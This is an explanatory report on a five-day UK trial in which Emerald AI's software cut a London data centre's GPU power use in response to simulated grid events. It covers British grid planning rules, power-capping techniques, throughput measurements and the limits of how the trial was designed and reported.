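# The National Grid trial of flexible power demand at an AI data centre in London

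## Why Britain's grid planners care whether data centres can cut demand

In December 2025 National Grid, the company that owns the high-voltage electricity network in England and Wales, joined a five-day trial to test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) data centre could cut its power use on request. The trial took place at a new London data centre run by Nebius, a cloud computing company. Emerald Conductor, software made by Emerald AI, raised and lowered the power draw of 96 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, in response to simulated events on the grid. The largest cut was 40%. The partners, who also included the chipmaker NVIDIA and the research institute EPRI, announced the results in March 2026 in National Grid's press release *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* and the white paper *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI,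 National Grid and Nebius.

A trial like this matters to a network company because power stations must generate electricity at almost the same moment customers use it, and the wires must be able to carry enough for the busiest hour of the year.

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) matches electricity generation to demand in Great Britain. Engineers in its control room monitor the frequency of the alternating current, which should stay close to 50 hertz (cycles per second). As NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* explains, the frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises in the opposite case. The engineers correct a mismatch mainly by paying generators to produce more or less, but NESO may also ask large consumers to change how much they use. Cutting demand by a megawatt (MW) does as much to balance the system as adding a megawatt of generation.

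Every cable and transformer can carry only so much power, and a new one can take years to plan and build. Planners therefore size the network for the highest demand they expect, which in Britain usually comes on a cold winter evening. In the winter of 2025/26 NESO recorded a peak of 47.3 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts), the highest since March 2018.

### How planners count a large customer

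NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard* (2026) sets the rules that the network companies and NESO must follow as a condition of their licences. Anyone planning a connection for demand has to provide for "group demand", the forecast maximum at the point where the customers take their supply. Where that point serves thousands of homes, the forecast can allow for the homes not all using their ovens at once. A single large data centre has no such averaging, so planners must count it at the most it might ever draw and assume it will draw that much on the coldest evening of the year.

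The white paper calls this "firm load" modelling, and National Grid says it treats most large data centres as fixed, "always on" demand. Local network companies do much the same. According to a project summary from the Energy Networks Association, they mostly manage their connection queues with fixed capacity values, based on the maximum power a customer may take from the network or send to it.

Planners compare this maximum with a limit that is lower than the total capacity of the equipment, because of a principle known as N-1. If N components are in service, the system must keep working after the loss of any one of them, such as a circuit or generating unit. In the standard, such a loss is a "secured event", and the requirement becomes stricter as the demand of the affected group increases. Customers who together draw less than 1 MW may have to wait for the repair. For a group between 60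 and 300 MW, the network must immediately supply all but 20 MW and restore the rest within three hours. Above 300 MW, it must supply essentially all demand without a break. On the main transmission network, planners must also provide for a fault that disconnects both circuits on one line of pylons. NESO applies the same principle when it runs the system, and holds enough backup power to cover the loss of the largest single source feeding the grid at the time.

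An imaginary substation has two transformers, each able to carry 100 MW. Planners count its capacity as 100 MW, because one transformer must be able to carry the full load if the other fails. The homes and businesses it serves draw 82 MW at peak, but exceed 70 MW for only 60 hours a year. A data centre applies for 30 MW.

| Situation | Existing customers | Data centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest evening, data centre at full power | 82 MW | 30 MW | 112 MW |
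| Coldest evening, data centre cut by 40% | 82 MW | 18 MW | 100 MW |
| The other 8,700 hours of the year | up to 70 MW | 30 MW | up to 100 MW |

If the data centre needs full power at all times, the planner has to allow for 112 MW of demand when a fault would leave only 100 MW of capacity. The remaining 12 MW would be without supply for far longer than the three hours the standard allows, because replacing a transformer takes so long. The planner must therefore turn the application down until a third transformer is in place, even though the existing equipment has room for the data centre for more than 99% of the year. If the data centre will drop to 18 MW in the worst hours, it can connect to the existing equipment.

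A data centre that can cut its demand quickly may have to do so far less often. Two working transformers can comfortably carry even 112 MW, so the only danger is that one fails during one of the 60 hours. A data centre that needs a day's notice would have to cut its load in many of those hours as a precaution. One that could respond before the surviving transformer overheated might run at full power through all of them and cut only after a fault, which in most years would not happen. After a fault, though, it would have to keep its load down in every busy hour until engineers had replaced the transformer, so it would need to be able to sustain cuts as well as make them quickly.

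The arrangement has limits even with these favourable figures. If the data centre failed to respond on a high-demand evening, 112 MW would flow through a transformer built for 100 MW. The arrangement also works only once at each substation. A second 30 MW data centre would take the total to 130 MW when existing customers drew 70 MW, so one or both sites would have to cut demand on many ordinary days. Flexibility lets a customer use spare capacity that the network already has, and the amount varies from place to place.

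### Firm connections, non-firm connections and paid flexibility

British network companies can already offer non-firm connections, which allow the operator to curtail a customer's supply, meaning cut it temporarily, when the system is constrained. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius define a firm connection as one designed to supply the customer's full capacity at any time, including during system stress and the standard faults that planners provide for. A customer with a non-firm connection can typically connect sooner, because the network company need not finish every reinforcement first. In return, the operator may cut up to 100% of the customer's demand during faults, outages or periods of high loading, typically without paying for the cuts, because the earlier connection is the customer's compensation.

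Paid flexibility is a separate arrangement in which a customer sells a measurable reduction in its load. The terms set how quickly the customer must respond, how fast its load must fall, how large the reduction must be, how long it must last and how many times a year the buyer may request it. Customers with firm connections can sell this service, as can non-firm customers when the operator is not already curtailing them. The buyers are usually system operators, which run flexibility markets where batteries and other generators also sell.

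A 40% cut can be useful by itself when a data centre sells it as flexibility, and in the invented example it is exactly enough. If a non-firm connection lets the network operator cut off the site's whole supply, a data centre that can shed 40% by slowing its computers must still cover the other 60% with batteries or on-site generators, or be willing to shut down. The white paper recommends both more non-firm agreements and better-paid flexibility markets, but the trial is more relevant to the markets, since nobody reported a cut deeper than 40%.

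The white paper also describes the firm-load assumption as a statutory requirement on planners, which makes it sound more rigid than it is. NESO's standard lets a customer ask for a less secure connection than the normal rules would provide. The change must not weaken the main network below its minimum standard, and it must not leave other customers with higher costs or a worse supply unless they agree. If a newcomer to the area later causes those conditions to be breached, the companies must make new arrangements. But outside a few listed cases, the standard does not count automatically disconnecting customers after a fault as transmission capacity. A planner who wants to leave out a transformer because a data centre has promised to cut demand therefore needs to know that the promise is enforceable and that the cut will happen every time.

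In its June *Connect Update* (2026), the energy regulator Ofgem reported that data-centre developers and their advisers had suggested an "N-1 connection", a non-firm connection that would depart from the standard. Ofgem was examining the technical risks with network operators. It accepted that non-firm connections may allow data centres to connect sooner, and said the industry wants such connections to remain voluntary and eventually become firm.

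An earlier connection date can matter a great deal to a developer. In *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, Cawley (2026) reported in October that the cloud company Nscale could not get enough grid power for a project billed as the UK's largest AI supercomputer. Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026) reports that the queue for demand connections had reached 125 GW by June 2025, well over twice the country's winter peak.

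### Who owns the wires and who balances the system

National Grid owns electricity wires but does not balance supply and demand, although one of its businesses ran the whole electricity system until recently. Its subsidiary National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) owns the high-voltage transmission network in England and Wales, and two other companies own the Scottish networks. According to National Grid's *Distribution and transmission connections*, transmission lines run above 132 kilovolts, up to 400 kilovolts, and local distribution networks carry the power on to homes and most businesses at lower voltages.

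NESO, by contrast, operates the system but owns no transmission equipment. It belonged to National Grid until the government bought it for £630 million. According to the Institute for Government's *National Energy System Operator (NESO)*, the purchase also removed a conflict of interest, since a private company had been giving the government strategic advice. NESO began work as a public body on 1 October 2024. Older documents call it National Grid ESO, which is one reason people still confuse it with National Grid. Besides balancing the system, NESO assesses connection applications with the companies that own the transmission network, and together they decide when and where a customer may connect.

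When frequency is falling, a megawatt saved in London helps as much as one saved in Leeds, and NESO would call for the cut. When a transformer is overloaded, only customers who draw power through it can help, and its owner has the most to gain. NGET, which builds wires, backed the London trial and, with EPRI, sent the instructions to the data centre. NESO, which would rely on the response in a national emergency, was not among the partners that announced the results, so the trial lacked its backing.

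Ofgem regulates both of them. Its principal duty is to protect present and future energy consumers, including their security of supply, so it must ask who pays for a new connection and who bears the risk if a data centre fails to cut its demand. It is working with the government and NESO to reform demand connections.

The other partners were EPRI, Emerald AI, Nebius and NVIDIA. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is a US nonprofit. The London trial was part of its Data Center Flexible Load Initiative, or DCFlex, which set out in 2024 to establish five to ten large demonstration sites. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* describes a further aim of creating a common framework for rating how flexible a large customer is, so that utilities and developers use the word in the same way. Emerald AI sells the software that the trial tested, and National Grid and NVIDIA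 have both invested in the company. *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reported that Emerald AI raised $150 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.05 billion. Nebius supplied the data centre, and NVIDIA makes the GPUs.

### What the computers are doing

A GPU does many simple calculations in parallel, which AI models need. A cluster is a set of GPUs joined by a fast network so that they can share work. A job is a single computing task submitted to the cluster, and it occupies some or all of the GPUs until it finishes or someone stops it.

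Training means building an AI model, or adjusting an existing one (often called fine-tuning), by running large amounts of data through it. Inference means using a finished model to answer requests, such as a question typed into a chatbot.

A data centre can reduce its load more easily when its work can wait. A training job that runs slowly for an hour finishes somewhat later, and most such jobs save their progress at intervals, so the operator can pause them at those points. A person waiting for a chatbot, however, notices a delay at once. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius point out that inference done in batches, with nobody waiting for each answer, can also slow down, and that an operator could send live requests to a data centre in another region. Industry respondents told Ofgem that a data centre devoted to AI training may be able to adjust its demand more than one that sells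 general cloud services, and that developers may be willing to design flexibility into a new building if it gets them connected earlier.

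## How Emerald Conductor lowers a GPU cluster's power

Emerald Conductor sits between the grid operator and the software that manages a cluster. It receives an instruction, such as a request to cut load by 30% for four hours, works out which jobs can use less power, and sends commands to the GPUs running them. It then checks the power readings against the request and adjusts the commands.

Emerald AI's staff and their partners have described two versions of the software. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) covers the one that ran in London. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) covers an earlier one that ran on 256 GPUs in Phoenix, Arizona, and gives more detail on how the software chooses between jobs.

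### From an instruction to power targets

A dispatch event is an instruction to a data centre to change its load. In London, NGET and EPRI submitted each event through a web portal that Emerald AI built. They entered the notice period, the size of the cut, the total duration, and the time allowed for each ramp (the planned fall in load at the start and rise at the end).

Conductor's grid interface converts these values into power targets, which are levels of load to reach or hold at particular times. In an invented example, a cluster normally draws 130 kilowatts (kW), the size of the one in London, and an event requires a 30% cut, reached over five minutes and held for four hours. The final target is 91 kW, 39 kW below the baseline (the load the cluster would have drawn without the event). The load must fall by 7.8 kW a minute during the ramp, so the interface also sets intermediate targets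 of 122.2, 114.4, 106.6 and 98.8 kW.

The GPUs have to account for the whole cut because Conductor cannot cap the cluster's ordinary processors (CPUs), network switches, storage or fans. If these use 30 kW of the 130 kW, the GPUs must fall from 100 kW to 61 kW, a cut of 39%, to bring the cluster down to 91 kW. To cut the whole cluster's power by 40%, the deepest cut in the London trial, the GPUs would have to fall to 48 kW, less than half their normal power.

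The 30 kW is a plausible guess. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, tested the B300, which has a power limit of 1,100 watts (W) and is from the same Blackwell Ultra generation as London's GPUs. At that limit, 96 GPUs would draw 106 kW, leaving 24 kW for everything else.

Some machines use much more power outside their GPUs. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a server with two smaller Blackwell GPUs and two large CPUs, and found that parts other than the GPUs used 41–45% of the energy. Those parts drew nearly the same power when the researchers restricted the GPUs. In a cluster where those other parts used 45% of the power, cutting the total by 30% would require cutting GPU power by about 55%.

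This also affects comparisons between the two trials. The Phoenix team measured only GPU power, while the London targets applied to whole racks of equipment. In the invented cluster, a 25% cut in GPU power would lower total power by only 19%.

### Which jobs can slow down

In London, Conductor used job priorities from SLURM, a widely used open-source program that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. Operators already set these priorities to decide which jobs run first. Conductor used them to sort jobs into flexibility tiers, which specify how much a job may slow down during an event. Critical jobs kept strict performance guarantees, and the power reductions came from background training and batch inference.

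This saves customers from labelling their jobs a second time. But a job's place in the queue is an imperfect guide to how much delay its owner can accept. For example, a student's low-priority training run may still have to finish by the next morning.

Williams and colleagues give no percentages for the London tiers. In Phoenix, the team set four tiers after consulting its industry partners. Each tier limits how much a job's throughput (the work it completes per second) can fall on average over three to six hours.

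| Tier | Permitted loss of average throughput |
|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None |
| Flex 1 | Up to 10% |
| Flex 2 | Up to 25% |
| Flex 3 | Up to 50% |

Because the limits apply to an average, Conductor can slow a job sharply for a short time. Over six hours, a Flex 1 job is allowed to lose 36 minutes' worth of work, so Conductor could stop it for half an hour and stay within the limit. If an event lasts at least as long as the averaging period, the job has no time at full speed to bring its average back up.

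The tiers are meant to become part of a service level agreement (SLA), in which a provider promises the owner of a job a certain level of performance. In Phoenix the team assigned the tiers to its own test jobs, so no customer had to agree to a slowdown. There is some commercial precedent for customers accepting slower service, however. *PowerSlider* (2026), a paper on running language models under changing power limits, notes that Google already sells a "Flex" version of its Gemini service, which costs less but has longer and less predictable response times.

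The mix of tiers determines how much the flexible jobs have to cut their power. One of the four Phoenix job mixes was half training and half inference, and 14 of its 32 machines ran Flex 0 inference. If every machine drew the same power, the other 18 would have to cut theirs by 44% to lower the total by 25%.

### Why a power cap saves more power than speed

A power cap is a software limit on the power a GPU may draw. In Phoenix, a small program on each machine set the caps by running `nvidia-smi -pl`, a command in NVIDIA's standard management tool. A GPU drawing more than its cap lowers its clock frequency until it is back within the limit. The job keeps running, but more slowly. The Phoenix team found that changing a cap added negligible overhead.

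Much of a busy GPU's power goes into switching its transistors on and off. This dynamic power is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage multiplied by the clock frequency:

P ∝ V² × f

A chip needs more voltage to run reliably at a higher frequency, so when the frequency falls, the voltage can fall too. If both fall by 10%, dynamic power falls by about 27%, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73. Engineers call adjusting the two together dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, or DVFS.

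The benefit shrinks as the cap gets tighter. At some point the voltage cannot go any lower without causing errors, and from there dynamic power falls only in proportion to frequency. The memory also needs power, and some current leaks through the transistors even when they are not switching. The table shows a hypothetical GPU that draws 1,000 W at full speed, including 700 W of dynamic power. Its voltage cannot fall below 80% of normal.

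| Frequency | Voltage | Dynamic power | Other power | Total | Power saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 700 W | 300 W | 1,000 W | – |
| 90% | 90% | 510 W | 300 W | 810 W | 19% |
| 80% | 80% | 358 W | 300 W | 658 W | 34% |
| 50% | 80% | 224 W | 300 W | 524 W | 48% |

Slowing this GPU by 20% saves 34% of its power. Slowing it by a further 30 percentage points saves only another 13 or so.

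A lower frequency may also slow a job less than the table implies. Some jobs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so slowing the computing part of the chip delays them little. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) capped the power of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs, which are one generation older than Blackwell, at levels from 200 to 700 W. The memory clock stayed the same at every level. On a test limited by memory speed, the H100 kept its full performance even at 200 W.

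Running a chatbot involves both kinds of work. When GPU frequency falls, reading the user's prompt slows almost in proportion, while generating the answer often slows very little, according to *PowerSlider*.

### Measured speeds under power caps

The Phoenix team tested power caps on NVIDIA's A100, an older GPU rated at 400 W. Jobs slowed little under caps close to 400 W, and slowed more as the cap was lowered. Mid-range caps slowed training from scratch more than fine-tuning or inference. The number of GPUs assigned to a job made little difference.

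Researchers at the Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center in Germany published more recent measurements in *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026). They ran Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, on H100 and H200 GPUs under a series of power caps. The table shows inference speed under each cap as a percentage of the speed at 700 W, the maximum power for both chips.

| Power cap | Share of maximum power | H100 speed | H200 speed |
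|---|---|---|---|
| 600 W | 86% | 98% | 95% |
| 500 W | 71% | 93% | 85% |
| 400 W | 57% | 84% | 75% |
| 300 W | 43% | 67% | 52% |
| 200 W | 29% | 36% | 24% |

With power limits of 300 W or higher, both chips lost a smaller share of their speed than of their permitted power. At 200 W, the H200 lost a larger share of its speed than of its permitted power. Training the same model slowed more on the H200, which kept 65% of its speed at 400 W, while the H100 kept 82%.

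Emerald AI has since studied how much this varies between training jobs. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) carried out 131 training runs on H200 GPUs, under caps from 200 to 700 W, for *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*. For each job, they divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of throughput lost and averaged the result over the caps. A ratio of 2 means that a job uses 20% less power when it runs 10% slower. The ratios ranged from 1.10 to 2.67, so on average every job's power fell by a larger percentage than its throughput.

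The median ratio was 1.27 for conventional "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, and 2.10 for fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. The mixture-of-experts jobs used memory more heavily, which fits the explanation that a slower clock delays a job less when the job is waiting for data.

Speed can also drop abruptly as the power cap is lowered. Luo and colleagues had a language model solve mathematics problems one at a time on their two Blackwell GPUs, which drew about 420 W each when no cap limited them. A 400 W cap did not slow the model, but a 300 W cap cut throughput to a third. A controller could not have predicted that drop from the 400 W result alone.

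Conductor controlled a different chip in London, and Colangelo and colleagues warn against comparing their ratios across GPU generations. The general pattern is well supported: the first power cuts reduce performance only a little, and deeper cuts reduce it much more. It is harder to say at what wattage that change would occur on a Blackwell Ultra GPU.

Conductor also needs data on each GPU's actual power draw because, as *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) explains, a cap has no effect on a GPU that is already drawing less. Zand and colleagues found that B300s drew 95% of their 1,100 W limit when running one image-recognition model and 36%, or about 400 W, when running another. A 700 W cap would cut the first job's power by a third and save nothing on the second. An operator can instead lock the clock frequency. This slows every job, but the resulting power depends on what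 the job is doing, whereas a cap directly limits power, which is what the grid operator cares about.

### Pausing jobs and taking GPUs away from them

Conductor can also pause a job, which saves more power per GPU than a cap. Stopping a training job without warning would lose the work since its last checkpoint, the saved copy of its progress. In Phoenix, Conductor therefore sent a stop request to the training software, which saved a new checkpoint and then suspended the job. Colangelo and colleagues treated this overhead as negligible, because grid events are infrequent and training jobs often run for days or weeks.

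An idle GPU still draws power. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a pair of GPUs used about 800 W while a model generated text and about 150 W while the model waited for other programs to finish. On those figures, pausing a job would save roughly four fifths of its GPU power.

The saving could be much smaller in a fleet whose GPUs are often lightly loaded. In *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, Li (2026) estimated the power use of 155,410 GPUs from records published by the Chinese company Alibaba. Low-priority jobs accounted for 6.0 MW, but pausing them all would save only 3.6 MW, because their GPUs would still draw 2.4 MW while idle. The records contained no power readings, so these figures depend on Li's assumptions about how much power each type of job uses. To save the other 2.4 MW, an operator would have to put the machines to sleep and later wait for them to start up again.

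The third control, resizing, changes the number of GPUs a job holds. A training job on 64 GPUs might save a checkpoint and restart on 32. It then runs more slowly, while the other 32 sit idle but still draw some power. Resizing is coarser than capping, but it is useful where an operator does not want to cap its GPUs. In one of the two main Phoenix events, Conductor used only pausing and resizing.

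Williams and colleagues mention using caps and pausing or delaying low-priority jobs in London, but they do not mention resizing jobs. A delayed job stays in the queue until the event is over, so it does not need a checkpoint. Williams and colleagues do not say how much each control contributed. Caps probably accounted for most of the power reduction in the fastest tests, since a large training job can take a while to save a checkpoint. In a separate American trial, Emerald AI also moved chatbot requests from one city to another.

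### Dividing the cut between jobs

The Phoenix team tried two main rules for deciding how much to slow each job. The "greedy" rule starts with the most flexible jobs and moves on to the next only if power must be cut further, so that it affects as few jobs as possible. The "fair" rule slows all the jobs in proportion to what their tiers permit, so a Flex 3 job slows by five times as much as a Flex 1 job, and a Flex 0 job does not slow.

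In the invented cluster, the GPUs must shed 39 kW of their 100 kW for four hours. Suppose they are running three jobs. Job A is in Flex 1 and uses 20 kW, while job B in Flex 2 and job C in Flex 3 use 40 kW each. Suppose any job slows by 10% if it loses 20% of its power, by 25% if it loses 40% and by 50% if it loses 60%, with the slowdown changing linearly between these points. These figures are close to the Erlangen results for inference on the H200. The tier limits apply to the average over the same four hours.

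| Job | Greedy: power cut | Greedy: slowdown | Fair: power cut | Fair: slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Flex 1, 20 kW) | 0 kW | 0% | 3.4 kW | 8.5% |
| B (Flex 2, 40 kW) | 15 kW | 23% | 14 kW | 21% |
| C (Flex 3, 40 kW) | 24 kW | 50% | 21.6 kW | 43% |
| All jobs | 39 kW | 29% | 39 kW | 27% |

Under the greedy rule, job C slows by the full 50% that its tier allows, job B supplies the rest of the power reduction, and job A runs at full speed. Under the fair rule, each job uses 85% of its permitted slowdown. The bottom row, which weights each job's slowdown by its normal power use, shows that the cluster as a whole loses slightly less work under the fair rule. This is because any job can give up its first few kilowatts with little loss of speed. The fair rule takes some of these from job A, while the greedy rule takes none and pushes job C into the range where each further kilowatt saved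 slows it much more.

The Phoenix results followed the same pattern. Caps alone with the fair rule gave the highest average throughput, while pausing jobs under the greedy rule affected the fewest jobs. The team judged that combining caps and pausing under the fair rule was the best compromise between keeping throughput high and affecting few jobs.

Pausing becomes more attractive when an event is short. If the invented event lasted only two of the four hours, Conductor could pause job C throughout, because the job would still do half its normal work over the four hours. With idle GPUs drawing a fifth of their normal power, this would save 32 kW. Job B would then have to save only 7 kW, and would slow by about 9% during the event.

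The tiers also limit the size of the cut. If all three jobs slowed as much as they were allowed for the full four hours, caps would save 44 kW, or 34% of the cluster's total power. A 40% cut would require 52 kW, so with these jobs Conductor would have to slow at least one beyond its limit or miss the target. The deepest cut that a data centre can offer for several hours therefore depends on how flexible its customers' jobs are that day.

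In a later simulation by Emerald AI, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues made larger cuts in power to the jobs they predicted would lose the least throughput for each kilowatt saved. They compared this method with cutting every job's power by the same percentage, and with the best possible division, which would need perfect knowledge of how every job responds. For a 30% cut in GPU power, their method closed 63% of the gap between equal percentage cuts and the best possible division. They have not yet tested it on a live cluster, and the simulation did not include tiers, so the method could slow a job whose owner could not tolerate the delay.

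### Predicting the effect and correcting the error

Conductor compares possible actions using forecasts of how each would affect a job's power use and speed. Before the Phoenix trial, the team ran every job and recorded how it behaved. A program called the Emerald Simulator used these profiles to predict the results of different combinations of caps, pauses and resizing, and recommended one that would meet the power target without breaking any job's tier limit. Conductor then wrote the new settings to a shared data store, and the program on each machine applied them.

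The simulator predicted cluster power with a root-mean-square error of 4.52% of the average power, which would be about 4.5 kW for GPUs drawing an average of 100 kW. This measure describes the typical gap between predicted and actual power, with extra weight on large errors. The predictions are accurate enough to choose a sensible plan, but a cluster that had to stay below a strict limit would need a safety margin or a way to correct for prediction errors.

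Profiling every job beforehand would be difficult in a commercial data centre, where customers submit new jobs without warning. In London, Conductor had no profiles of the jobs or information about when they would start or finish. It built a library of "power signatures", which describe how each type of job responds to caps and pauses. At first it relied mainly on feedback, comparing the measured power with the target and adjusting the caps to close the gap. As it gathered more data, it could increasingly predict the right settings in advance.

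Prediction helps because feedback corrects an error only after it has happened. Suppose the hypothetical cluster is holding at 91 kW when a new job starts on eight idle GPUs and adds 6 kW. With feedback alone, the cluster would exceed its target until the controller took another reading and lowered some caps. A controller that already had the power signature of that type of job could reduce other jobs' power first, or start the new job under a cap.

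Standard GPU readings may be a quicker way to judge an unfamiliar job than testing it under different caps. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues tried to use them to predict a job's ratio of power saved to throughput lost. A single measure of memory activity accounted for about half of the variation in this ratio between jobs, but mostly because it differed between mixture-of-experts and dense models. Among the dense models alone, it had no predictive value.

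Conductor also cannot rely on GPUs to stay within their power caps. When Ujeniya and colleagues set a 200 W cap on H200s running a memory-heavy test, the chips drew about 250 W. In the Erlangen benchmarks, AMD's MI300X did not reliably stay within caps below 400 W. A controller that only added up the caps it had set would count the target as met while the cluster was still drawing too much power.

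In London, Conductor therefore worked from measured power. The GPUs reported their own use about once a second, but the targets applied to whole racks, and the rack meters gave readings only every 20 seconds or every minute. A second part of the power model estimated rack power between those readings by adding an estimated load for the CPUs, network and storage to the GPU readings. Emerald AI used the slower meter data to train this model and check its estimates. In a cut that had to be complete within 40 seconds, the rack meters would have given two readings at most, so Conductor had to rely largely on the estimate. Williams and colleagues give no error figure for the London model, whereas the Phoenix model's error was 4.52%.

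## How the London trial was set up and measured

The cluster that Conductor controlled in London had three racks of 32 Blackwell Ultra GPUs each. It drew about 130 kW, roughly the average use of 400 British homes. A 130 MW data centre, the size that concerns grid planners, would draw as much power as a thousand such clusters.

Nebius's site was among the first in the UK to switch on this generation of GPU, and it was still coming online during the five-day trial. Williams and colleagues describe the cluster as operating "under production conditions", but EPRI notes that the partners took it out of active production for the tests. The trial therefore ran test jobs on commercial hardware. The service level agreements that the partners report keeping were performance limits on those jobs, and no paying customer had to accept a delay.

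### The jobs on the cluster

Emerald AI and Nebius chose the jobs together. The white paper by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius lists five models, all being fine-tuned.

| Model | Developer | Handles | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 20B | OpenAI | Text | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | Meta | Text | Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation |
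| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Meta | Text and images | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Qwen 2.5 7B VL | Alibaba Cloud | Text, images and video | Supervised fine-tuning |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers where people or another model preferred one over the other.

A scheduler picked jobs from this list at random and launched a new one whenever enough GPUs were free. In most experiments, some jobs started and finished several times an hour, so the cluster's power rose and fell even without an event. Conductor had to hold its power targets without advance information about which job the scheduler would pick next.

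In other ways the arrangement was easier for Conductor than a commercial cloud. The same few kinds of job recurred, so Conductor had time to learn how each one responded to a power cap. The scheduler also kept the cluster busy, so there was always load to shed. When jobs are short, a controller can also save power by holding back the next ones in the queue, which it could not do if a single training job occupied every GPU for a month.

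Williams and colleagues add batch inference to the list of jobs, but neither account mentions a live chatbot or any other service with users waiting for answers. The white paper reports that critical jobs ran without "latency spikes" in one test, although latency usually means the time a user waits for a response, and none of the listed jobs had users waiting. Emerald AI tested live inference separately in the United States.

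The two accounts also omit the share of jobs that counted as critical. As in Phoenix, the larger that share was, the more the flexible jobs had to slow down.

### How the grid partners sent events

NGET and EPRI used the web portal remotely, and according to the white paper Emerald AI did not know beforehand what notice, size, duration or ramp times they would choose. Some events were deliberate surprises, with no notice or ramp time, and the senders did not know which jobs were running. In one test NGET and EPRI sent four events within ten hours, at times of their choosing. This blind testing is the best feature of the design because Emerald AI could not wait for a convenient moment or prepare the cluster. The published accounts do not say how many events were surprises.

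The partners based several scenarios on real incidents, including a surge in demand during a televised football match and the sudden loss of two power plants after a lightning strike in 2019. In other tests, the cluster had to cut its power use for two to ten hours, or follow a signal of the grid's carbon intensity (the emissions from each unit of electricity) that changed every five minutes.

### The framework behind the scenarios

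EPRI designed the scenarios with Flex MOSAIC, its framework for classifying how flexible a large customer is. EPRI's slides *DCFlex Data Center Flexible Load Initiative* (April 2026) set out five classes.

| Class | Notice before a cut | Length of a cut | Share of the year's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: critical peaking | A day | Under 5 hours | About 1% |
| B: peaking | A day | Under 5 hours | 5% or more |
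| C: prolonged | A day | 24 hours or more | Under 10% |
| D: fast | Over 5 minutes | Under 2 hours | Over 8% |
| E: fully grid responsive | Over 5 minutes | 24 hours or more | Over 30% |

Customers in classes C and D must also meet the requirements of A and B, and class E covers everything.

The surprise events in London gave no notice, which made them harder than class D requires. But the longest cuts lasted about ten hours, well short of the 24 hours in classes C and E. A five-day trial also cannot show whether a data centre's customers would accept cuts for 8% of the year, or about 700 hours. EPRI's accounts of the trial do not assign the cluster to a class.

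The framework could not have provided complete criteria for passing the trial. Rahkonen (2026) found that it gives little guidance on how deep a cut in power should be or how the load should ramp, in *Grid flexibility classification gives structure to demand response*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators.

Flex MOSAIC was also unfinished when the trial took place. EPRI's development timeline begins in December 2025, the month of the trial, and EPRI released the framework in March 2026. An undated earlier proposal, EPRI's *Introducing, Integral*, has a different set of classes and labels them illustrative. EPRI acknowledges that the London tests both drew on the framework and informed its design. EPRI Journal's *How a Common Language for Flexibility Can Speed Large Load Interconnection* (2026) also presents the trial as evidence for developing Flex MOSAIC.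 It notes that planners can rely on a customer's class only if someone has measured the customer's performance against the definitions.

### Twenty-two events, not two hundred

National Grid's press release reports "more than 200" simulated grid events, and Adshead repeats the figure in the Computer Weekly article *National Grid, Nebius and Emerald hail datacentre power throttling*. The white paper reports 22 dispatch events and more than 200 power targets. Williams and colleagues refer to more than 200 "distinct" power events in their introduction, but to 22 dispatch events in their account of the experiment.

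Twenty-two is the right number of events. One event can contain many targets, which explains the larger figure. A signal that changes every five minutes, for example, sets 96 targets in eight hours. The larger figure may also include limits on how fast the load could change, because the white paper sometimes counts "power targets and ramp rates" together. (National Grid has made another slip since. National Grid's *Innovation Annual Summary 2025/26* (2026) refers to "96 AI clusters", when there was one cluster of 96 GPUs.)

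The difference matters to a planner who wants to know how often a data centre might fail to respond. If a site failed in 13% of events, and each event were independent, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 22 events without a failure (0.87²² ≈ 0.05). A perfect record over 22 events therefore rules out only failure rates above about 13%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A perfect record over 200 independent events would lower that limit to 1.5%. But targets set a few minutes apart, within one event and on one cluster, are not independent. If Conductor meets its target at 3:00, it will probably also meet the one at 3:05.

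### What the meters covered

Conductor kept a running estimate of rack power using the GPUs' own readings and data from the slower rack meters. The GPU readings came through NVIDIA's management software, and Nebius supplied the rack meter data.

The rack meters are a useful check because they do not depend on Emerald AI's software or the GPUs' own sensors. They check long cuts much better than fast ones. A meter that reports every 20 seconds gives 1,800 readings over ten hours, enough to reveal any sustained drift from the target. During a fast cut it gives only a few readings, and these can lag behind the actual load. If the load fell steadily from 130 kW to 91 kW in 40 seconds, and each reading was an average over the previous 20 seconds, the meter would show about 120 kW, then 101 kW, and would reach 91 kW only after a minute. The one-second GPU readings largely make up for this, since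 the GPUs account for nearly all of the change in power.

The published accounts do not say whether Emerald AI tested its power model on rack data held out from training. A model tested only on its training data can look more accurate than it is.

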